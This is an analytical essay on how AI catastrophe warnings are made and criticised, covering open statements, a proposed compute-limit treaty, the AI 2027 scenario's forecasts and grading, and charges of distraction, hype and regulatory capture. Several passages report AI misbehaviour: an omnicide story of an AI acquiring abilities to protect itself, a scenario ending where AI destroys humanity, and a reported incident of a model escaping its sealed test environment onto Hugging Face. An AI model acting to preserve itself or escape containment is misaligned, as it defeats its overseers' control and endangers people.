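One way to start the chain from warning to action is for many experts to sign the same short text. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders.

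The organisers wanted to create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who worries about extinction may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, without realising that many colleagues share the worry. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming-out" for worried people in the industry, according to a news report copied on the site techyes. The announcement post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

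The signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk asked for the risk to be made a priority and deliberately left open what anyone should do about it. Earlier that year, another open letter had called for a six-month pause in AI development, and some experts who agreed about the danger had rejected the pause. Hendrycks told the New York Times that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message". He did mention guardrails, new institutions and the precedent of cooperation on nuclear risks in the Center for AI Safety's press release (2023), but signing the statement did not mean endorsing any of these.

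As soon as the statement appeared, it showed that prominent experts were worried, because anyone could read the signatories' names. It is much weaker evidence of how strongly they felt, since signing took little effort and committed nobody to anything.

### An argument with a treaty attached

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding remotely like today's, everyone will die. The title states this forecast as a conditional, and their demand that nobody build it follows directly from the condition.

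They set out what this would take in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website. States would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone within their borders from doing so. A new international agency would monitor every computing cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips used for AI. A similar agreement, proposed in MIRI's 2026 *Summary*, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to reach the higher limit, which is why the draft treaty can leave small clusters unmonitored.

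The draft borrows from arms control. Its agency resembles the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and its main article goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons because Yudkowsky and Soares believe that even one violation could be fatal. They say that they are not experts in international law and that their numbers are guesses.

A reader can support such a treaty without sharing the book's near-certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which lays out a version of the proposal, asks how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. But the probability still matters, because the agreement could delay superintelligence, and any good it might do, for decades.

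The book tries to turn belief in the danger into demand for action. Some advocates prefer to talk about job losses or AI-assisted terrorism, which sound less strange, and hope to lead people gradually to the larger danger. Soares replies in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that listeners notice when someone is hiding their real concern, and that a remedy for deepfakes would not stop superintelligence. He also recalls a dinner where guests raised the risk of terrorism and an elected official said he had much more dire fears, of AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity. This suggests that some politicians take the larger danger more seriously than their advisers do, though people who agree to dine with Soares are not a random sample. He concedes that the officials who agree with him cannot solve the problem unless many more join them.

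The campaign group PauseAI tried to turn readers of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* into supporters. On a web page named after the book, it advertised readings in four countries where people could "begin to use their voice" for a treaty.

### Stories that answer "But how?"

Many people who hear that AI could kill everyone cannot picture how it would happen. To help them, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It defines "omnicide" as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts the possibilities into five categories by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. Each category has a story.

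- Nobody intends it. Robots take over work and then politics, machines turn farmland into solar fields because it pays better, and most people starve.
- States intend to kill. Governments program "red lines" into huge fleets of military drones, and one automatic counterattack sets off the next until the war is global.
- An institution does. A robotics company fighting its own government releases a deadly pathogen and offers its private vaccine as a bargaining chip.
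- A small group does. Terrorists rehearse the attack in a simulated world until their plan has no weak points left.
- An AI system does. A social media program acquires more general abilities to protect itself, and the economy it helps to run eventually has no use for people.

The five categories cover every case of omnicide, so humanity has to avoid all of them to survive. Critch and Tsimerman present them as avoidable, and hope that public discussion will give large institutions the support they need to take preventive measures. But they don't recommend any measures, because someone would have to hold the power to prevent omnicide, and they considered who that should be too political a question for their paper.

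People who warn about AI try to change beliefs, and there is some evidence that this addresses the right disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Explaining how a catastrophe could happen at least addresses that disagreement, whereas appealing to the value of human life would not.

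However, a detailed story can show only that something is possible. Each extra detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely. Readers who find the drone war far-fetched may also dismiss the possibility of any war between states, although one could start in many simpler ways.

### Asking for a specific rule

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg reported on it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. The first signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack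 Obama.

The institute also hoped to create common knowledge of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. Its call for a prohibition mainly helps to link belief to demand, since it gives people of very different politics one rule to ask for. To show that the public was on their side, the organisers published a poll of Americans alongside the call. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the second figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the other 95% may want many different things and some may have no opinion, so the 64% is the better measure of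 support for the rule.

Although the demand is specific, its supporters can still disagree about what they have asked for. The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

### With and without a remedy

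| Example | What its supporters ask for | Of whom | Link it is meant to strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Priority for reducing extinction risk | Nobody in particular | From experts' fears to public belief |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | A treaty with limits on chips and training | States | From belief to demand, and from demand to shared restraint |
| Critch and Tsimerman, 2025 | Attention to five kinds of danger | The public and policymakers | From experts' fears to public belief |
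| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | A conditional prohibition | Unstated, in practice governments | From belief to demand |

A warning that names no action can attract people who wouldn't agree on what to do, including the heads of competing companies. Others can then attach an action to it later. ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* quotes the 2023 statement and lists its famous signatories under the claim that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent the danger. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the signatories had all endorsed a prohibition.

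Fewer people will sign a warning that names an action, but such a warning is easier to use. A legislator can draft the rule, opponents can say what is wrong with it, and everyone can see later whether it passed.

Critics argue that a warning without a feasible remedy leaves people frightened and helpless. Forlini (2026) made this criticism of Jacob Coxon's resignation post in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. The post named no law to pass and no project to shut down, and she thought it more likely to create anxiety than change. Dupuy cites the finding that communities recognise a risk only as far as they think solutions exist, which supports Forlini's criticism.

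One reply is that discovering a danger is a different job from designing a remedy, and an early warning gives other people time to design one. Forlini herself allows that a vague warning from an insider may make it easier for colleagues to speak. Campaigners also try to give their audience something to do. ControlAI, for example, offers tools for contacting lawmakers in one to three minutes. That is feasible, but efficacy also requires believing that the action works, and one email is a long way from an international prohibition. The treaty has the opposite weakness, since its terms are clear but many people doubt that governments would sign it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause".

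### Building what one calls deadly

Some of the most prominent warnings come from people building the technology, and many listeners conclude that they can't be sincere. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25% while running one of the leading AI companies. Bridge engineers, by comparison, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

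The developers' usual reply is that no single company can stop the race by leaving it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would give up its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. The AI researcher David Krueger described the chief executives as "desperate" in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). In his view, they are scared of what they are a few years from building and want something to defuse the race, but generally do not believe anything can.

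In the invented game above, this reply works for a laboratory that counts disaster as a loss of 60, since it would race if its rival did and still sincerely want both to stop. The reply fails if the loss is 120, because one laboratory's withdrawal lowers the risk from 20% to 15%, a reduction worth more to it than staying in the race. A developer that considers extinction an almost unlimited loss therefore needs a stronger premise: that its own withdrawal would not reduce the risk, or would increase it by leaving the field to someone more careless. Every company in the race can believe this about itself, but at least some of them would be wrong.

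Yudkowsky and Soares give a less flattering explanation in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. They grant that money and competition play a part, but think that people in the industry have grown used to risks that would horrify other engineers. They also suspect that some executives accept the arguments without feeling them, like the people in Dupuy's examples who knew of a danger but did not believe in it. If so, the builders are sincere in a shallow way, and their behaviour is a poor guide to the size of the danger.

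In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch. They point out that executives' motives have no bearing on what a superintelligence would do. Researchers also raised the alarm years before the executives' companies existed. This is a good answer for anyone who can assess the technical arguments, but most people cannot and have to decide whom to trust, so motives matter to them.

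For those people, a developer's lobbying is better evidence than its decision to keep building. A company that cannot slow down alone should welcome a rule that slows its rivals too. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. If a company opposes every binding rule, its claim that it would stop if its rivals did too becomes hard to believe. Opposition to a single state bill is weaker evidence, because the company might have honest objections to that bill and state laws do not bind competitors in China.

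Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that Amodei, as Anthropic's chief executive, should not decide how fast everyone develops AI, because the company is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

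## The case for accurate forecasts instead of alarms

Some forecasters think they should only report what they expect, with probabilities that others can later score for accuracy, rather than issue warnings meant to change what developers do. They would leave persuasion to campaigners and decisions to governments and voters.

Governments need accurate forecasts partly because they have to compare dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a severe pandemic has a 6% chance of happening in the next decade and an equally deadly AI disaster has a 2% chance. If AI experts announce 10% to get attention while epidemiologists report 6%, a government that trusts both will spend too much on preventing AI disasters and too little on vaccines.

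Governments also need more than a probability to make a decision. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an April report from the research organisation RAND, points out that decisions also depend on values, available options, constraints such as budgets, and tolerance for risk. A government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and act differently. A forecaster who inflates a probability to get a certain decision has made part of that decision for the people responsible for it.

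Another reason is that forecasters earn trust through a record that other people can check. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p, the squared error will on average be q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the cost of shading the number. Someone who believes 10% and announces 30% should expect an error of 0.13 instead of 0.09, and over many forecasts the difference will show. (This assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event.)

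A forecast can be scored only if it states a probability. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the safety research group Redwood Research examined Anthropic's forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual work. Redwood expected the forecast to be clearly proven wrong by the middle of 2027. But it could not tell how wrong Anthropic would be in that case, because some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", implied a probability above 50% and others did not.

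Probabilities exaggerated for effect are also useless to anyone who doesn't know how much they were exaggerated. An announced 30% could be the speaker's actual estimate or a tripled 10%. Jonas's readers face the same problem if he described tyranny only to frighten them.

### How *AI 2027* was written

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, puts being correct first, ahead of explaining its ideas to a wide audience and reaching powerful groups. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), its best-known work, is a scenario published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI systems at a fictional company called OpenBrain take over its coding in early 2027 and then its research, which leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two alternative endings, one in which the AI race continues and AI destroys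 humanity, and another in which the developers slow down and people survive.

The AI 2027 team wrote their scenario one period at a time, starting with the present to mid-2025 and asking at each step what would happen next. When they reached the end, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. They also pointed to Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he wrote a similar scenario for the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as almost entirely right. Its errors included placing American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 instead of 2022, and expecting a rise in AI propaganda.

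Kokotajlo and his co-authors said that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". They added in a footnote that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that they were "emphatically" not doing so, since they hoped the events would not happen. This rules out that motive but not the motive of warning people, since a person who warns of a disaster also hopes it will not happen. They also wrote in the foreword that they hoped to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". The hopeful ending was less of a forecast than the other one. They wrote it second, and found it harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point.

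In the podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, acknowledged that its many details made it less likely to come true as written. If a story contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. Readers should therefore score the details separately, as the forecasters later did.

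### How the dates moved

The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI to arrive (their mode). Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The medians are later than the mode because AGI might arrive much later than the most likely year but not much earlier. The table shows how two of the medians changed, with AGI defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

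| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the figures up to January. It also criticizes press coverage, such as a Guardian article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. The criticism is fair, but naming a scenario after a year makes that mistake easy, and the original text explained the difference between the mode and the median only in a footnote.

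By April the forecasters were moving their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. They had estimated that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. In November, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%. Patel's summary also says Kokotajlo expects superintelligence "next year", which doesn't follow from that probability.

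Advocates of accurate forecasts think forecasters should revise their predictions when the evidence changes. Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because someone who chose numbers to frighten people would have had little reason to publish later dates.

### How the scenario compares with events

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The AI 2027 scenario had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best system reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The scenario had put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most. The graders averaged by category because seven of the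 fifteen predictions concerned computing power; averaging the predictions individually would have given 75%. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data suggested progress at about 75% of the predicted pace.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at roughly 70% to 90% in their most recent review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August. They considered the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They judged the chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", mostly wrong because China had apparently not merged its AI projects. Their biggest error was expecting the public to rank AI much higher among the issues they care about. The survey they used showed no increase, though they doubt it was a good measure.

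The forecasters were grading their own predictions. An outside count, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), found in April that 27 of 53 predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four were behind. Most of the rest were still emerging or too early to test. It also draws a parallel between Anthropic's Mythos and the scenario's Agent-2, which OpenBrain withholds from the public in January 2027 because of its dangers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, nine months earlier than in the scenario.

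A critic quoted on the site Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mainly reflects benchmark scores and data centres. The figure for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of the prediction. The objection is serious because everything in the scenario after 2026 depends on uplift. Uplift is also hard to measure. For coding alone, the August review cites estimates ranging from 1.04 times normal speed, in a study by the evaluation group METR, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The scenario has therefore done well on the visible signs of progress but less well on the mechanism that is supposed to produce superintelligence.

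### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Someone who has forecast AI revenue and benchmark scores well may still be unable to estimate the chance of extinction. The best-known argument that nobody can is the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

It is hard to justify a numerical probability that superintelligence will cause human extinction. There are no past cases to count, as insurers count accidents, and AI researchers have no theory comparable to the tested physics that astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, which people can trust only if the forecaster has a track record, and nobody can build a track record on extinction. Scoring rules also penalize exaggeration of rare events very little. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance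 is 0.01% overstates the danger a hundredfold, but this adds only about 0.0001 to the average squared error.

Narayanan and Kapoor point to a forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on other questions gave 0.38%. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that one person's hunch is not such a reason. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

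Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are similarly unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey, researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, defended probabilities for unique events in another 2024 essay. He argued that although each election or war happens only once, one can still check whether about a fifth of the events a forecaster rates 20% likely happen. This answers the claim that such numbers are meaningless, but it does not show that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting extinction.

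Sarma and colleagues reply differently, arguing that planners don't need an agreed probability. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 without waiting for consensus on the odds, even if they think it unlikely. But somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to plan for, and that is a rough judgement of probability.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Both tournament figures are far above the risk of collapse that engineers accept for a bridge, so either would justify paying for safety research and outside tests. The case for a treaty that delays the benefits of superintelligence for decades is stronger at the higher figure than at the lower one, so it can't be settled with an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of eight, or by much more if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

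### A published forecast acts on the world

Forecasters who only want to inform people still influence them. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and that could affect American policy whether or not its authors intended it to. An accurate forecast would have to allow for such reactions, as in the r(p) example, but the *AI 2027* forecasters could hardly have known that the vice president would read their work.

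Sarma and colleagues list "reflexivity", the tendency of forecasts to shape what they predict, among the limitations of current methods. They observe that influential models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment, and they also treat investment as evidence about the future, because investors risk their own money. But if a forecast of early AGI draws money into data centres, the spending makes AGI more likely to come early, and the next forecaster may count that spending as independent confirmation.

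To remedy this, they propose that outsiders test the influential models and that forecasting institutions stay independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own report is not fully independent in this sense, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its first draft. Testing would expose weak assumptions, but it would not stop people from reacting to a sound forecast.

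### One forecast with action and one without

A forecaster who publishes two conditional forecasts doesn't have to guess how the audience will react. To use invented numbers, the forecaster might put the risk at 20% if the race continues and 5% if governments agree to slow it. If governments read this and agree, that doesn't make the 20% forecast wrong, because it applied only if the race continued. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have neglected forecasts partly because a single figure such as 20% gives little indication of whether any particular action would change the risk. A pair of conditional forecasts provides that information.

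The AI Futures Project has moved towards this approach. In August 2026 its forecasters admitted that they had never been clear about whether their forecast dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Their supplementary material had implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. The dates now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

A month earlier, AI Futures Project had published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The two dates show what the plan is meant to achieve, but they are not full risk forecasts because they don't give the likelihood of catastrophe with or without the delay.

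Even a full pair of conditional forecasts would be hard to score. Only one of the conditions can come true, so nobody will observe what would have happened under the other. Often neither will hold exactly, for example if one country slows AI development and another does not.

A pair of forecasts, one of the risk if an action is taken and one of the risk if it isn't, can mislead people about what the action achieves. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm or alarming. In a calm world the risk is 10% without a treaty and 5% with one, and governments sign in one case out of ten. In an alarming world the risk is 40% without a treaty and 20% with one, and governments sign in nine cases out of ten. The treaty halves the risk in both worlds. Yet the overall risk is 18.5% where governments sign and 13% where they don't, because they mostly sign when the danger is already high. Reporting only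 these two figures would make the treaty look harmful. A useful forecast would compare the risk with and without a treaty in the same circumstances. Estimating that requires a theory of what causes what, which is where optimists and pessimists disagree most.

Governments and companies also need to know which condition is likely to hold. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a column on a company website, reports that the forecasters gave their recommended plan a 3% to 15% chance and a full-speed race a 25% to 50% chance. Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate for the plan by the time he discussed it on a Lawfare podcast. This forecast, too, can affect whether the outcomes it describes happen.

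## The case that catastrophe warnings mislead the public

Critics of catastrophe warnings say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today, that it advertises the companies' products, that it helps large companies shape regulation in their own favour, and that it rests on speculation by people who have often been wrong. A critic can make one of these charges without the others, though people often run them together. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees that AI is already doing harm, that many of its risks are real and that the leading companies are guilty of hubris. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he rejects the forecast that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030.

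Critics who say that catastrophe warnings distract the public, advertise AI or encourage self-serving regulation are making claims about the effects of warnings, not about how dangerous AI is, so they need evidence about those effects.

### Distraction from present harms

In May 2023, Wachter and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the open letter calling for a pause by arguing in *No need to wait for the future* (2023) that AI already posed a danger. That October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government would not "rush to regulate" a technology that nobody yet understood. Mittelstadt objected in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023) that researchers had already done much to map AI's main social and ethical risks. On this view, treating AI as a mystery gives governments an excuse to delay regulation.

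In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) lists fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes among the harms that urgently need laws. He cites the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who thinks extinction claims may obscure such harms, whether or not anyone intends it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that technology executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

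Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, offers the most evidence. The paper contrasts AI executives with American cigarette companies, which decided in 1953 to answer the science on smoking by calling for more research. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future dangers, which make present dangers look small. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning societal collapse. But in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's words about extinction. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed for themselves, and she afterwards pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

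This sequence fits the charge but doesn't establish it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between those documents and the speech, and it would have changed how officials saw AI even if nobody had warned of extinction. In 2024, after the speech, the European Union adopted the AI Act, which regulates present uses such as hiring and policing. To support the charge, a critic would have to show that governments did less about fraud or discrimination than they would have without the warnings. Researchers have also run experiments on whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

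People who warn of catastrophe can reply that some rules address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Requiring developers to test their models and report failures, for example, helps against fraud as well as loss of control. The reply is weaker for copyright or biased hiring software, which need their own laws, and legislators have limited time.

Ball also thinks the warnings shift responsibility from companies to machines. In 2026 an OpenAI model that was meant to stay in a sealed test environment got out and reached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Many news reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying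 attention. Her correction is a good one, but it offers little reassurance about the danger, because carelessness by developers is one way people could lose control of a more capable system.

### How talk of extinction could lock in policy

An early policy choice can become hard to reverse once laws, budgets and expert advisers have built up around it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the story of AI catastrophe is creating such "lock-in effects". Probabilities and dates make the story seem precise, and the people who supply them come to be treated as experts. A claim that some measure would cut the risk by a certain percentage implies that governments should adopt it, and the idea that time is running out puts pressure on them to act quickly. Public attention and money are limited, so whatever is spent on AI catastrophe is unavailable for other problems.

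Their policy examples include von der Leyen's speech and the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on extinction risk, to chair a European working group on general-purpose AI. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. Critics of the bill said it steered American debate towards speculative threats.

Bareis and his co-authors then reviewed the academic literature to see what supports the story. A search of two databases returned 233 results, which they narrowed to 81 peer-reviewed papers. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, politics or ownership that AI development depends on. The reviewers conclude that extinction scenarios are better described as "wishful worries", a term for problems that would be nice to have instead of today's. They want policymakers to focus less on the worst conceivable outcome and more on who controls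 AI and how people use it now.

The review shows how academics write about extinction, but it cannot show that their papers changed what governments did. SB 1047 is a poor example of lock-in because California's governor vetoed it, and because it would have made large companies test their models and accept legal liability, which many critics of those companies want. The review also counts Vice President Vance's ties to the investor Marc Andreessen as a sign that extinction fears reached the centre of American policy, although it calls Andreessen an accelerationist.

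One of their arguments is now out of date. They searched the literature in September 2024, and they commend a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad for pointing out that hardware growth was slowing and research was becoming less productive. AI has since improved at coding even faster than the *AI 2027* forecasters expected. Thorstad may still be right that physical limits will eventually slow AI, but current trends no longer suggest that this is happening.

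Companies can also gain influence over policy without frightening anyone. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) analyses two optimistic essays from 2024, one by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and one by Dario Amodei. Both essays present advanced AI as the next stage of history and the writer's own company as indispensable to it, leaving out any future with slower development or different leaders. Barkett adds that a close reading cannot show whether the essays persuaded readers. If such essays do narrow the choices people consider, warnings are only part of the problem, and a company that stopped issuing warnings would keep much of its authority.

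### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product could destroy civilisation is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. Critics call this "criti-hype", the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that repeats and feeds on a technology's hype. Jacob Coxon insisted in his resignation post that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) replies that a sincere warning can still work as marketing. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share sales, and investors will pay that much only for something immensely powerful.

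The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and that seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Marcus thinks, more broadly, that a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because with every new alarm "VCs [venture capitalists] toss in billions more."

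Seventeen days is a short time to arrange a deal of that size, so the investors had probably been negotiating before the essay appeared. They may also have invested because they liked Anthropic's sales. Stronger evidence would be investors paying more for companies that warn than for similar companies that don't, or customers rating a product more highly after hearing a warning. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026, which is weak evidence against the theory because share prices move for many reasons. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that AI leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington. Serazio's own research also fits the theory badly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and empowerment, which suggests that companies prefer to reassure when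 they pay for advertising.

The New Republic also argued that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and more research, were too modest for someone who believed AI might soon destabilise civilisation. That was a fair objection to the January essay, but it is now out of date. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called in June for mandatory testing, and by the end of November he wanted the government to have the power to block training.

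The usual reply to the advertising charge is that some insiders gave up lucrative careers. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. TheWrap reported that Mrinank Sharma, who built Anthropic's safeguards research team, quit the field. Ball accepts that Coxon and Evan Hubinger are sincere. But leaving a company doesn't always end a person's financial interest in it. The New Republic notes that OpenAI recently let current and former employees sell shares, and more than 600 of them made a combined $6.6 billion.

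Warnings from people with no AI product to sell are harder to explain as marketing. Nick Bostrom warned of the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. David Krueger helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute and left it in early 2024. He told Mattila, in an interview in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction was "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Marcus would answer that campaigners have interests too, since he estimates they have raised close to a billion dollars. But campaigners who want to ban a product are unlikely to be promoting it.

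None of this disproves Serazio's version of the charge, because he allows that the speakers mean what they say. The advertising effect, if it exists, would come from how the audience interprets the warnings.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself instead of the public. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of this in November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Sacks answered that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small developers could not absorb them.

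A hypothetical audit costing $10 million a year would equal 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 20% for one that brings in $50 million. The burden on small companies therefore depends on whom the rule covers. Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts at about a hundredth of the computing associated with leading models. A higher threshold would spare more small companies, but it would also exempt more of the models that anyone can download and alter, which worry many safety advocates.

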